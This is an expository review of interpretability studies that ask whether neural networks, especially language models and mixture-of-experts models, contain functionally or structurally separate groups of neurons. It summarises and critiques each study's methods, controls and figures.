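Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained more than 300 fully connected image classifiers and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer using several measures of similarity. Under the input-based measures, two neurons are similar if their activations vary together across images, or if changes to the same pixels affect both. Under the output-based measures, they are similar if changing either one has much the same effect on the network's final scores. For each measure, the researchers searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

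Input-based measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, as did output-based measures. The input-based groupings had little in common with the output-based ones, and the results were similar in wider or deeper networks. Training made the two kinds of grouping only slightly more alike. Lange and colleagues think the groupings may match better in larger models trained on more structured tasks, but did not test this.

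Coherence, at least as the image score measures it, depends on inputs, while importance depends on outputs. A network could therefore do well on both because some of its clusters are coherent and others are important, even if none is a module in the ideal sense. It would be better to report both ranks for every piece. If the two ranks were independent and no better than chance, only one piece in 400 would rank first on both.

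The same experiments support the idea that dropout produces copies. Dropout raised Q more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, although the effect was much weaker in wider networks. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Dropout hardly changed the number of groups, but it made the neurons within each group more alike.

Another approach is to choose a function first and then look for the parts responsible. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) do this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by training a mask that selects the weights a function needs. Comparing those weights with clusters found from the weight graph would test whether the clusters have a function more directly than measuring accuracy averaged over a whole test set.

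### Replacing class labels

Text has no class labels, but the right answer at every position is the next token, so a group's importance can be measured as the rise in a language model's loss when the group is removed. Averaging over all text would hide specialised groups. If 1 per cent of the text is French and removing a group raises the loss only on French, by 1 nat, the overall average rises by just 0.01 nats. (A rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) The tester therefore needs separate results for different kinds of text, and the range across those kinds can replace the range across classes.

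Choosing which kinds of input to compare is harder with text than with labelled pictures. French and English passages may also differ in topic, length and difficulty, and a group of neurons could respond to any of these. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows one way to reduce this problem, using a language model trained on code. One set of prompts contains a Python keyword used as a keyword, such as "for" starting a loop, and a second set contains the same word in a string, comment or name, with similar code around it. Wilam selects the 5 per cent of neurons whose responses differ most between the two sets, removes them, and measures the loss only where Python's grammar determines the next token.

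Removing these neurons did more damage than removing random sets of the same size for 14 of 16 Python constructs. The median difference was 0.40 nats. For "try", it was 5.95 nats, enough to divide the right token's probability by nearly 400. Wilam used 200 random sets for each comparison and found that a few did far more damage than the rest, so 19 sets might give a poor idea of the normal range. Changing the proportions of different kinds of surrounding code also changed the neurons' measured responses more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix.

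The study chose these neurons by their responses, so it doesn't test clusters in the weights, but a tester could use the same prompts and loss measure on such clusters. The image score needs a substitute for text, because a program can't change a word in small steps as it can a pixel. The program could instead search a large collection of text for the passages that most activate a group of neurons, and compare the result with the same search for random sets of neurons.

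Total reward is the obvious substitute for accuracy when testing a policy that acts in a game, but it is harder to interpret because removing neurons changes the policy's actions and therefore what it encounters next. One bad jump near the start can end an episode before the policy reaches a locked door, so a group of neurons that only affects jumping would also appear to matter for finding keys. A tester can separate these effects by recording situations from the intact policy and measuring how much each removal changes its choice of action in them. Full episodes are still necessary to find out whether those changes matter, and every cluster and random set should be tested from the same starting positions so that differences in starting position don't affect the ranking.

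## Language models: grouping neurons by what they respond to

A transformer's weight graph is hard to build, so most researchers who look for modules in language models start from activations. They group neurons that respond to similar inputs. This directly tests whether a model contains such groups, but it reveals little about how the neurons are connected, and it needs controls as much as the 2021 work did.

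### Dividing T5 into experts

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether neurons with the same function gather in the same part of a layer. The neurons in an ordinary feed-forward layer have no meaningful order, so the layer has no ready-made parts. To define parts, the researchers borrowed the idea of experts from mixture-of-experts models. They studied Switch Transformer, which has 16 experts in every second layer, and T5, which has none.

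Zhang and colleagues divided T5 using MoEfication, a method that several of them had published a year earlier. It groups correlated neurons in a trained feed-forward layer into experts of equal size. A layer of 3,072 neurons, for example, becomes 16 experts of 192. Zhang and colleagues used only the grouping and still ran every neuron, so the divided T5 gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

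MoEfication only works on models with ReLU neurons. Many current language models use smooth or gated neurons instead, so nobody can simply repeat the study on them.

The researchers defined 576 "sub-functions", each a problem with two possible answers. In 529 of them, the problem is to tell which of two senses a word has. In another 39, each covering one type of fact, it is to tell true statements from false ones made by swapping one of the names. The last eight come from standard language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The researchers recorded each neuron's highest activation on each text and measured how well these values separated the two answers. The score runs from 0.5 for a useless neuron to 1 for a perfect one. For each sub-function, they counted the top-scoring 1 per cent of neurons in each layer as specialised.

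If specialised neurons were assigned to experts at random, the number in each expert would follow a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from a bag. Zhang and colleagues added up each expert's counts over all the sub-functions of one type. They called the expert functional if random assignment would produce a total that high less than one time in a thousand. The table gives the percentage of functional experts.

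| Model | Division into experts | Word senses | Facts | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, trained | MoEfication | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch Transformer, untrained | Random | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Random | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

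A quarter of T5's random experts passed the one-in-a-thousand threshold for word senses, so the threshold doesn't work as intended. The calculation treats the sub-functions as independent, but one neuron can be specialised for many of them. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, about 31 are specialised for each of the 39 types of fact, so the average expert has a total of about 75. If the same 31 neurons were specialised for every type of fact, an expert that received five of them by chance would have a total of 195 and pass easily.

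Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, so the relevant comparison is with a random division of the same trained model. MoEfication finds three and a half times as many functional experts for facts as the random division does (21.4 per cent against 6.1), but only a third more for word senses.

A cleaner test in the appendix treats each sub-function separately. Random experts then pass 0.1 per cent of the time, as expected, while T5's experts pass 3 to 4 per cent of the time and Switch Transformer's 10 to 14 per cent. The gathering is therefore real, though modest in T5. For any one type of fact, a layer has on average about 0.6 functional experts out of 16, so many layers have none.

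Grouping neurons by activation makes this test partly circular, as it did for the image classifiers. The researchers divided the untrained T5 only at random, not with MoEfication, so the T5 results don't show how much of the gathering comes from training and how much from the way MoEfication sorts neurons. The Switch Transformer results don't have this problem, because the model's designers fixed the experts before training.

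To see whether the experts matter, the researchers divided each of T5's last four layers into 96 smaller experts, ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the answers to four language tests, and added random noise to the activations of chosen experts. Noise in the top 10 per cent, or about 3 per cent of the experts in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent and left the model close to guessing. When the noise affected more than 6 per cent of the neurons in these layers, it did more damage in whole experts than in an equal number of individually chosen neurons, even the most predictive ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in an expert cooperate.

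Accuracy also fell on five other tests that were not used in the ranking. The experts evidently matter for language tests in general, but the experiment did not identify any ability that was unaffected by the noise. The researchers compared the chosen experts with random neurons but not with random experts, so adding noise to any few experts might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

The effect was much weaker in Switch Transformer. The researchers trained it briefly on seven tests while restricting which experts the last four layers could use. Average accuracy was 74.5 per cent with only the functional experts, 72.8 per cent with an equal number of other experts, and 73.2 per cent with no restriction. On two of the seven tests, the model did better without the functional experts than with no restriction.

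Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch to see when the experts formed. They saved a copy of each model every 5,000 steps over 200,000 steps of training, and ranked the experts and neurons in each copy by how well they predicted each sub-function. The ranking of experts became stable after about 15 per cent of training, when its correlation between successive copies reached 0.9, while the ranking of neurons took about 75 per cent. They conclude that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and then develops the function of each neuron.

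Averaging may explain at least part of this. An expert's score is an average over many neurons, and averages fluctuate less than individual scores. Random groups of neurons took longer to settle than the real experts did, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. Random groups all have similar averages, so tiny changes can reorder them, while groups that differ clearly will keep their order. The result shows that the experts differed from one another early in training, but it is less certain that they formed a modular structure into which neurons later settled.

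The study supports the claim that neurons can be grouped by what they respond to, most convincingly for Switch Transformer. It provides no evidence of structural modularity, because neurons in the same feed-forward layer have no weights between them, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how strongly the experts in one layer connect to those in another.

### Sorting neurons and prompts together

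Zhang and colleagues chose the functions in advance. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm that jointly finds groups of neurons and the kinds of text that activate them, across all layers at once. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 7,000 prompts from seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each prompt, they averaged the size of each neuron's activation over all the tokens. They expressed this average in standard deviations from the neuron's own mean, so that neurons with typically large activations would not count for more than others.

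In this scheme, a module is a set of neurons together with a set of prompts that activate them strongly. The score of a division into K modules is

L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation over every pair of a neuron and a prompt in the same module. Maximising ξ alone tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones, so B rewards balance. If module k contains uₖ neurons and sₖ prompts, then

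B = K / (1/(u₁s₁) + 1/(u₂s₂) + … + 1/(uₖsₖ))

B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, so a single small module can lower it a lot. Suppose there are four neurons and four prompts, and a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. If two modules each have two neurons and two prompts, both sizes are 4 and B is 4. If one module has a single neuron and a single prompt and the other has the rest, the sizes are 1 and 9 and B is 1.8.

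The algorithm, called IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The result can depend on the starting point because the algorithm only makes the best single move at each step.

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. Besides L, they measured how well a simple classifier could identify a new prompt's category from only the average activation of each module. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for the largest model with the logistic regression classifier.

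| Modules | ξ | L (millions) | Best L of another method | Accuracy (%) | Best accuracy of another method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8 | 79.9 |

IterD's lead on L means little, because IterD was designed to maximise L and the other methods were not. The accuracies are a fairer comparison. IterD leads on them by two or three points with ten or more modules, and ordinary K-means clustering comes close to it.

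These results do not show that the model has modules. Yu and colleagues compared clustering methods on the same trained models and did not report a test on an untrained or shuffled one. In a rough calculation for pure noise, with ten groups of 700 prompts each, a neuron's average over a group would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and the highest of its ten averages would be about 0.06. The observed ξ of 0.70 is far above that, so different prompts certainly activate different neurons.

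An untrained model would be a much stricter control. Chinese text, English prose and computer code consist of different tokens, and even random weights turn different tokens into different activations. Some of the modules might depend on such differences. Yu and colleagues used a language model to identify what the prompts in each of five modules had in common. One set was short, direct queries, and another was mostly text in languages other than English. The other three, which are harder to explain by length or alphabet, were instructions to play a role, requests for fiction, and programming problems.

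The word "decoupled" in the paper's title describes a rule of the method more than a finding. The method assigns every neuron and every prompt to exactly one module, whatever the data look like. Yu and colleagues say they adopted this rule to keep the problem simple, and that activations can later show which other modules a neuron takes part in. They also discarded prompts that fit more than one category, which removed the texts most likely to activate several modules at once.

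The balance term also favors modules of equal size. The 7-billion-parameter model has 530,432 feed-forward neurons, so ten equal modules would give a B of 37.1 million. IterD reached 35.9 million, so its modules were almost the same size. If a language model used far more neurons for grammar than for poetry, the objective would lead the algorithm away from the true division.

Two of the more detailed results still fit the claim about what neurons respond to. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 split into narrower ones at K = 20, including one for debugging and one for software and systems. Modules for simple queries had most of their neurons in the first layers, whereas the number of neurons for algorithmic programming peaked at layer 23. Yu and colleagues did not remove any module to see what the model could no longer do. Their method also does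 not use the weights between neurons, so the study provides no evidence about structural modularity.

### Skills spread across weight matrices

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses "module" for a much larger unit, an entire weight matrix. Each layer of the Llama 2 models in the study has seven such matrices, four for attention and three in the feed-forward part.

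They linked the matrices to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each set, such as planning or working memory. The researchers then pruned a separate copy of the model for each set and recorded how much of each matrix remained. A matrix's importance for a set is the share of its weights that remained, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. If 80 per cent of the weights remained and accuracy changed by 10 percentage points, the importance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A matrix is strongly linked to a skill if it is important for the sets that need that skill, and two matrices are strongly linked if they share skills. The researchers divided this network of matrices into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a division with a high Q.

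Each community of matrices had its own mix of skills, with p-values below 0.05 at every level of pruning and in all three versions of the model. But the skills did not group into the standard categories of cognitive science, such as memory and language. The adjusted Rand index between the communities of skills and these categories stayed between roughly −0.05 and 0.08, where 1 means the groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

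Bhandari and colleagues then retrained only the matrices in one community, on questions that needed that community's skills. The weights changed more than when they retrained an equally large random set of matrices, but accuracy was not clearly better. Retraining every matrix gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that skills are spread widely across interdependent communities, and compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having weaker localisation than human brains.

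The retraining result is more informative than the near-zero index. If a skill were located in a few matrices, training those should have worked better than training random ones. The index is harder to interpret because the links between skills depend partly on which skills ChatGPT listed together and which occur in the same question sets, so the categories could fail to appear for reasons unrelated to Llama.

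A matrix with millions of weights is also a very coarse unit. A specialised group of a few hundred neurons could sit inside one matrix without being detectable in this network. The study is therefore evidence against strong localisation at the level of whole matrices, but it doesn't establish whether neurons form specialised groups. It also doesn't test wiring, because it links matrices by shared skills rather than by how strongly the output of one feeds into another.

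### Neurons for rare tokens

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) comes closest to a negative result for neurons. Liu replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average, in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, and measured how much the loss changed. For common tokens, a neuron's influence fell smoothly with its rank, but for rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons, which Liu calls plateau neurons, mattered considerably more than the same curve would predict.

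Liu tested whether plateau neurons form modules by building a graph whose edges were correlations between the neurons' activations, then searching it for communities with the Louvain algorithm. Liu compared the results with those for 100 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. In GPT-2 XL, two sets of plateau neurons had modularity scores of 0.11 and 0.07, against 0.09 for the random groups. In Pythia-410M, the scores were 0.05 and 0.03, against 0.04. None of the differences was significant, and spectral clustering produced the same result.

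Liu also looked for attention heads that might direct rare tokens to the plateau neurons, but no head seems to specialise in this. Removing the most influential head reduced the neurons' activation by about 8 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42 to 45 per cent.

Random groups of the same size are a good control, and better than anything Yu and colleagues used. But the modularity score measures how well the plateau neurons divide into smaller groups. If they all belonged to one tight module and were equally correlated with each other, the set would not divide, and its best score would be zero. The test can therefore rule out several separate modules among the plateau neurons, but not the simpler possibility that they form a single module. To test that, Liu would have had to compare the correlations among plateau neurons with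 their correlations to the rest of the layer.

The result is also narrow, covering at most a few dozen neurons in one layer of each model. The paper defines rare tokens inconsistently: the main text sets the boundary at the median frequency, while the appendix requires fewer than 100 occurrences in a training corpus. The result is weak evidence against functional grouping in language models generally, and because the edges are correlations, it provides no evidence about structure in the weights.

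### What trained experts specialise in

Many large language models are now built as mixtures of experts, with their neurons already grouped. A small component called a router chooses the experts for each token, so researchers can study what each expert is used for. Some earlier studies found that experts specialise in topics, such as biology or code, but others found that routing depends mostly on the token itself or on grammar.

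Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the typical expert as a specialist in a narrow task, and argue that both earlier descriptions are slightly inaccurate. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. For each of hundreds of experts, they collected texts on which the expert made a large contribution to the residual stream, asked a language model to describe what the texts had in common, and had another model check the description on new examples.

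That example shows how the disagreement could arise. A researcher who sorts texts by topic would find that the expert is most active on mathematics, while one who sorts by token would find that it responds to brackets. Both would be right, but neither would have noticed that it performs the same function in LaTeX documents on any subject.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether single neurons in experts have clearer roles than neurons in ordinary, dense models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of computer code, using 1 to 64 neurons. In the mixtures, one neuron was often almost as good as 64. Dense models usually needed more neurons, and the gap between the two kinds of model was widest for mixtures that use the smallest fraction of their experts on each token. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since OLMoE, which uses 1 billion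 parameters per token, did better than a related dense model that uses 7 billion.

The comparison favours mixtures because, for each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer and, in mixtures, from any expert. A layer with 128 experts gives 128 chances to find a good neuron set, while a dense layer gives one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent to it, which may leave out difficult cases. If the finding holds up, though, neurons in experts are better suited than most to clustering methods that assign each neuron to only one group.

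Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the neurons inside the experts of six models. They used mathematics, medicine, code, chat and Chinese texts, and scored every neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. The score combines the neuron's activation, the length of its output vector and the router's weight for its expert. They then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each domain.

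The neurons selected using two separate samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent. The overlap was 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains, and would be about 6 per cent for random selections. Part of the overlap comes from routing, because a neuron scores zero when its expert is not in use. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. The domain therefore affects which neurons are active within an expert as well as which experts the router picks.

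They also looked at neurons selected for only one domain. They called an expert enriched for a domain if it held significantly more of that domain's exclusive neurons than its size and general popularity would predict. The last column of the table shows how much larger a share of tokens these experts received from their own domain than from the others.

| Model | Experts enriched for a domain (%) | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons they hold (%) | Extra share of tokens from their own domain (percentage points) |
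|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2 | 83.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 83.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4 | 83.4 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 23.3 | 66.4 | 3.7 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.5 | 72.4 | 13.5 |

In five of the six models, experts specialise by topic to a fair degree. Qwen1.5-MoE is the oldest of the Qwen models here, and a study of its routing alone might well have concluded that its experts do not specialise by topic. Even in the other models, an expert usually serves several domains, and the neurons for one domain are spread over many experts. Zhou and colleagues think this is why studies of whole experts have disagreed. They also find support for the token account, because tokens that occur in every domain explain some of the overlap between domains. But most of the difference between domains remained when they compared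 only those shared tokens.

Which neurons were selected depended on the format of the task as well as its topic. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks on the same kind of content shared 35 per cent of their selected neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. A tester who takes medical text from an exam and code from a programming exercise could mistake a difference in format for a difference in subject.

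The same study's results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that experts settle before neurons. Between consecutive saved copies of OLMoE, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99 during the main phase of training, against 0.94 for neurons. In another model, OpenMoE, the figures were 0.92 and 0.84. These small changes added up, and the correlation for OLMoE's neurons between the first and last saved copies was only 0.34. Neurons kept changing rank even when the router hardly changed how it distributed tokens. However, summing over an expert's neurons again smooths out some of the change in the expert rankings.

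Zhou and colleagues also used their scores to decide which neurons to prune, and their choice of texts strongly affected which abilities survived. When they removed half of the neurons in Qwen3's experts, its score on a set of programming problems fell to 4 per cent if they had chosen the neurons using texts from eleven domains, but only to 67 per cent if they had used just the five domains that involve generating text. This shows that the model needed some of those neurons for programming, which their responses alone could not show.

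A mixture of experts provides limited evidence for the wiring claim, because clear specialisation within a layer would not in itself produce a low n-cut. The neurons that respond to medicine in one layer would also need strong virtual weights to the neurons that respond to medicine in later layers. Both studies base their scores on activations, routing and the size of what a neuron or expert writes to the residual stream, none of which shows which later neurons read that output.

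## Language models: whether different abilities depend on different neurons

Activations alone can't show whether a model needs a group of neurons for one ability and not for others. Han and colleagues looked for such groups by interfering with neurons in six large language models and measuring the effect on 46 tasks. Their results are the best evidence so far that such groups exist, but other studies have found weaker divisions, or neurons that every ability needs.

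### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To test one neuron, a researcher can run the model on the first version, give the neuron the activation it had on the second, and measure how far the model's output shifts from "are" to "is". Testing every neuron this way would take more than a million runs per pair, because the models each have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons.

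Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer rises per unit increase in the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and each extra unit raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution is 0 for a neuron whose activation falls from 8 to 2 without affecting the verb, and also for a neuron that strongly affects the verb but has the same activation in both versions. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues checked the estimates with ablation.

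For each task, they added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. The models have 24 to 123 billion parameters, come from four families and were all given extra training to follow instructions. They included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

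The 46 tasks fall into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning has nine tasks on arithmetic, four on logic and seven on code and algorithms. Han and colleagues note that neuroscientists have not tried many of the tasks on people, so which domain each task belongs to is partly a hypothesis.

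### How separate the four domains are

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each list has 1,311 neurons, two lists would share about 300 neurons at 12.9 per cent overlap and about 76 at 3.0 per cent. Two random lists would share only one or two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance.

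A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlap, and the groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, but did not specify which tasks belonged together.

In the ablation test, the model performed one task while the activations of neurons selected for a different task were replaced. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the task being performed. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

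| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks (points) | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
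| All | 46 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall loss of 25.9 points because its many tasks supply about two-thirds of the same-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the loss would be 19.1 points. Language has the clearest separation. Social reasoning has the weakest, and its ablation results are not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Interfering with other domains' neurons lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop caused by interfering with social neurons.

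In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how heat changes a rubber band. When they set its top language neurons to zero, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they set its top physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, it reached wrong conclusions in sound grammar.

### The other 99.9 per cent of neurons

The division between domains is much sharper among the most important neurons than among the rest. The study's supplement repeats the analysis with larger and smaller selections of neurons. The overlaps in the table below are averages over all six models. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct alone, with each domain weighted equally.

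| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap between domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Some of the rise in overlap between domains is due to chance, because longer lists share more neurons. But two random lists of 5 per cent would overlap by only 2.6 per cent, so chance explains only a quarter of the 10.2 per cent overlap. The ablation figures also indicate that many neurons outside the top 0.1 per cent affect performance and are less specific to one domain.

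The selected neurons also matter less than the main results suggest, because the model can mostly do without them, even though they can push it towards a wrong answer. Replacing their activations in the same model with averages, instead of values from the alternative problem, reduced the loss within domains from 18.3 points to about 4.5. With zeros, the loss was about 5.0. Other domains lost less than 1 point on average either way. For physical reasoning, the loss with averages was only 1.8 points.

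The method can also overlook the neurons that contribute most to the reasoning. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions differ only in whether the question asks which statement is right or which is wrong. Both versions require the same deduction, so a neuron that helps with it may have the same activation in both and get an attribution of zero. A neuron that distinguishes "right" from "wrong" would get a high attribution. The same problem affects a sorting task that switches between ascending and descending order.

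Han and colleagues also calculated attributions only at the last token before the answer. A neuron that responds to the word "keys" earlier in the prompt would not be selected unless its activation also differed at that last token. The four groups therefore consist of neurons that help choose between two answers at the end of the prompt, and a model could share far more of its earlier processing between domains.

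### Whether shared wording explains the groups

Tasks in the same domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a template that asks for the physical outcome, gives two solved examples and ends with a new case and the word "Answer", so 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks share this template. Neurons that choose between the two labels in the examples could rank highly on all seven tasks without representing any physics. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples, which may be one reason why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. Zhou and colleagues found that a task's format affects which neurons are most active, so shared format is a serious possible explanation for the overlap.

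The smallest version of GPT-2 provides a partial control. When Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on it, it got 77 per cent of the language pairs right but 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. Its neurons for language were separate from the others, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were hardly separate from one another. Without the language tasks, overlap within domains was 1.6 times the overlap between domains, while the six large models had ratios of 3.5 to 5.9 on the full set of tasks. Because GPT-2 had processed the same prompts, the researchers conclude that the four groups depend on a model being able to do the tasks.

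That conclusion is reasonable but doesn't rule out an effect of the templates. GPT-2 usually rated the same answer as more likely for both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching relies on the model responding differently to the two versions, so it had little to find. The lists of GPT-2 neurons were also very short, since 0.1 per cent of its neurons is only about 37. A model that does respond differently could still use the same neurons for several tasks because the tasks share a format.

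The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of wording and meaning. The most successful measure was SBERT, a model that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar vectors. Its groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half that of the groups based on neurons. After the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared significantly more neurons. But the remaining difference was only 0.14 standard deviations with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures, so similar meaning may account for a good part of the effect.

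A clearer check would be to put both physical and social questions into each of several templates. If the neurons do the reasoning, the overlap should be greatest between questions from the same domain, and if they handle the format, it should be greatest between questions that share a template.

### Localisers and the language network

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, a test that compares people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this test to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, rather than feed-forward neurons. A Llama model with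 8 billion parameters has 131,072 of them.

Removing the top 1 per cent of these units severely impaired all ten models the researchers tested. They give five models' continuations of "The quick brown fox" as examples. All five were correct before the removal and nonsense afterwards, with Mistral-7B only repeating the word "fool". Removing the same number of random units made no difference to four of the five, while Gemma-2B wrote about a "lazy lamb" instead of a lazy dog. Removing even the top 0.125 per cent had a large effect on tests of grammar and general language understanding.

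The results for reasoning were much less consistent. To find reasoning units, the researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. Removing the selected units did the expected damage in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning. In the other models, it did no more damage than removing random units.

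Method is a more likely explanation than model size for why Han and colleagues found clearer groups. A localiser selects units by what they respond to, and a unit can respond to hard sums without helping to solve them. Attribution patching takes the effect on the answer into account. Han and colleagues did use larger models, with at least 24 billion parameters compared with at most 13 billion in the localiser study, but their results show no trend with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 in both the 24-billion and 70-billion models, and the highest ratio, 5.9, came from a 32-billion model. The localiser study also used only one test each for reasoning and social inference, and ten stories of each kind is a small sample.

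The two studies also differ on what happens to reasoning when a model loses its language neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the model can no longer understand its input, so it fails at every task given in words. Han and colleagues found that interfering with language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. The effect is small partly because of how the intervention works. Two versions of a sum have the same grammar, so a grammar neuron may have the same activation in both. Setting the neurons to zero avoids this problem, but it still lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

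The two groups of researchers probably mean different things by "language". Sentences differ from made-up words in vocabulary, meaning and grammar, all of which a model needs to read any question. "Key" and "keys" differ in a single grammatical detail. Units selected by the first comparison should therefore matter for almost everything, while neurons selected by the second could matter mainly for grammar.

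Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest another explanation. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser selected these outliers, setting them to zero would break the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

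This is plausible but fits poorly with the other localiser results. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that divides the difference in activation by how much the activations vary, so a large activation alone would not get a unit selected. And if such comparisons generally picked out the outliers, ablating the units chosen by the reasoning and social localisers should have broken the models too. In most models, it did no more harm than ablating random units. Random units with equally large activations would have been a better control.

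### Neurons that every task needs

All of a model's abilities do seem to depend on some of the same neurons. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for these neurons with just four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four, then set more and more of them to zero until the model failed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons. They define a neuron more broadly than usual, counting single rows or columns of the matrices in attention layers.

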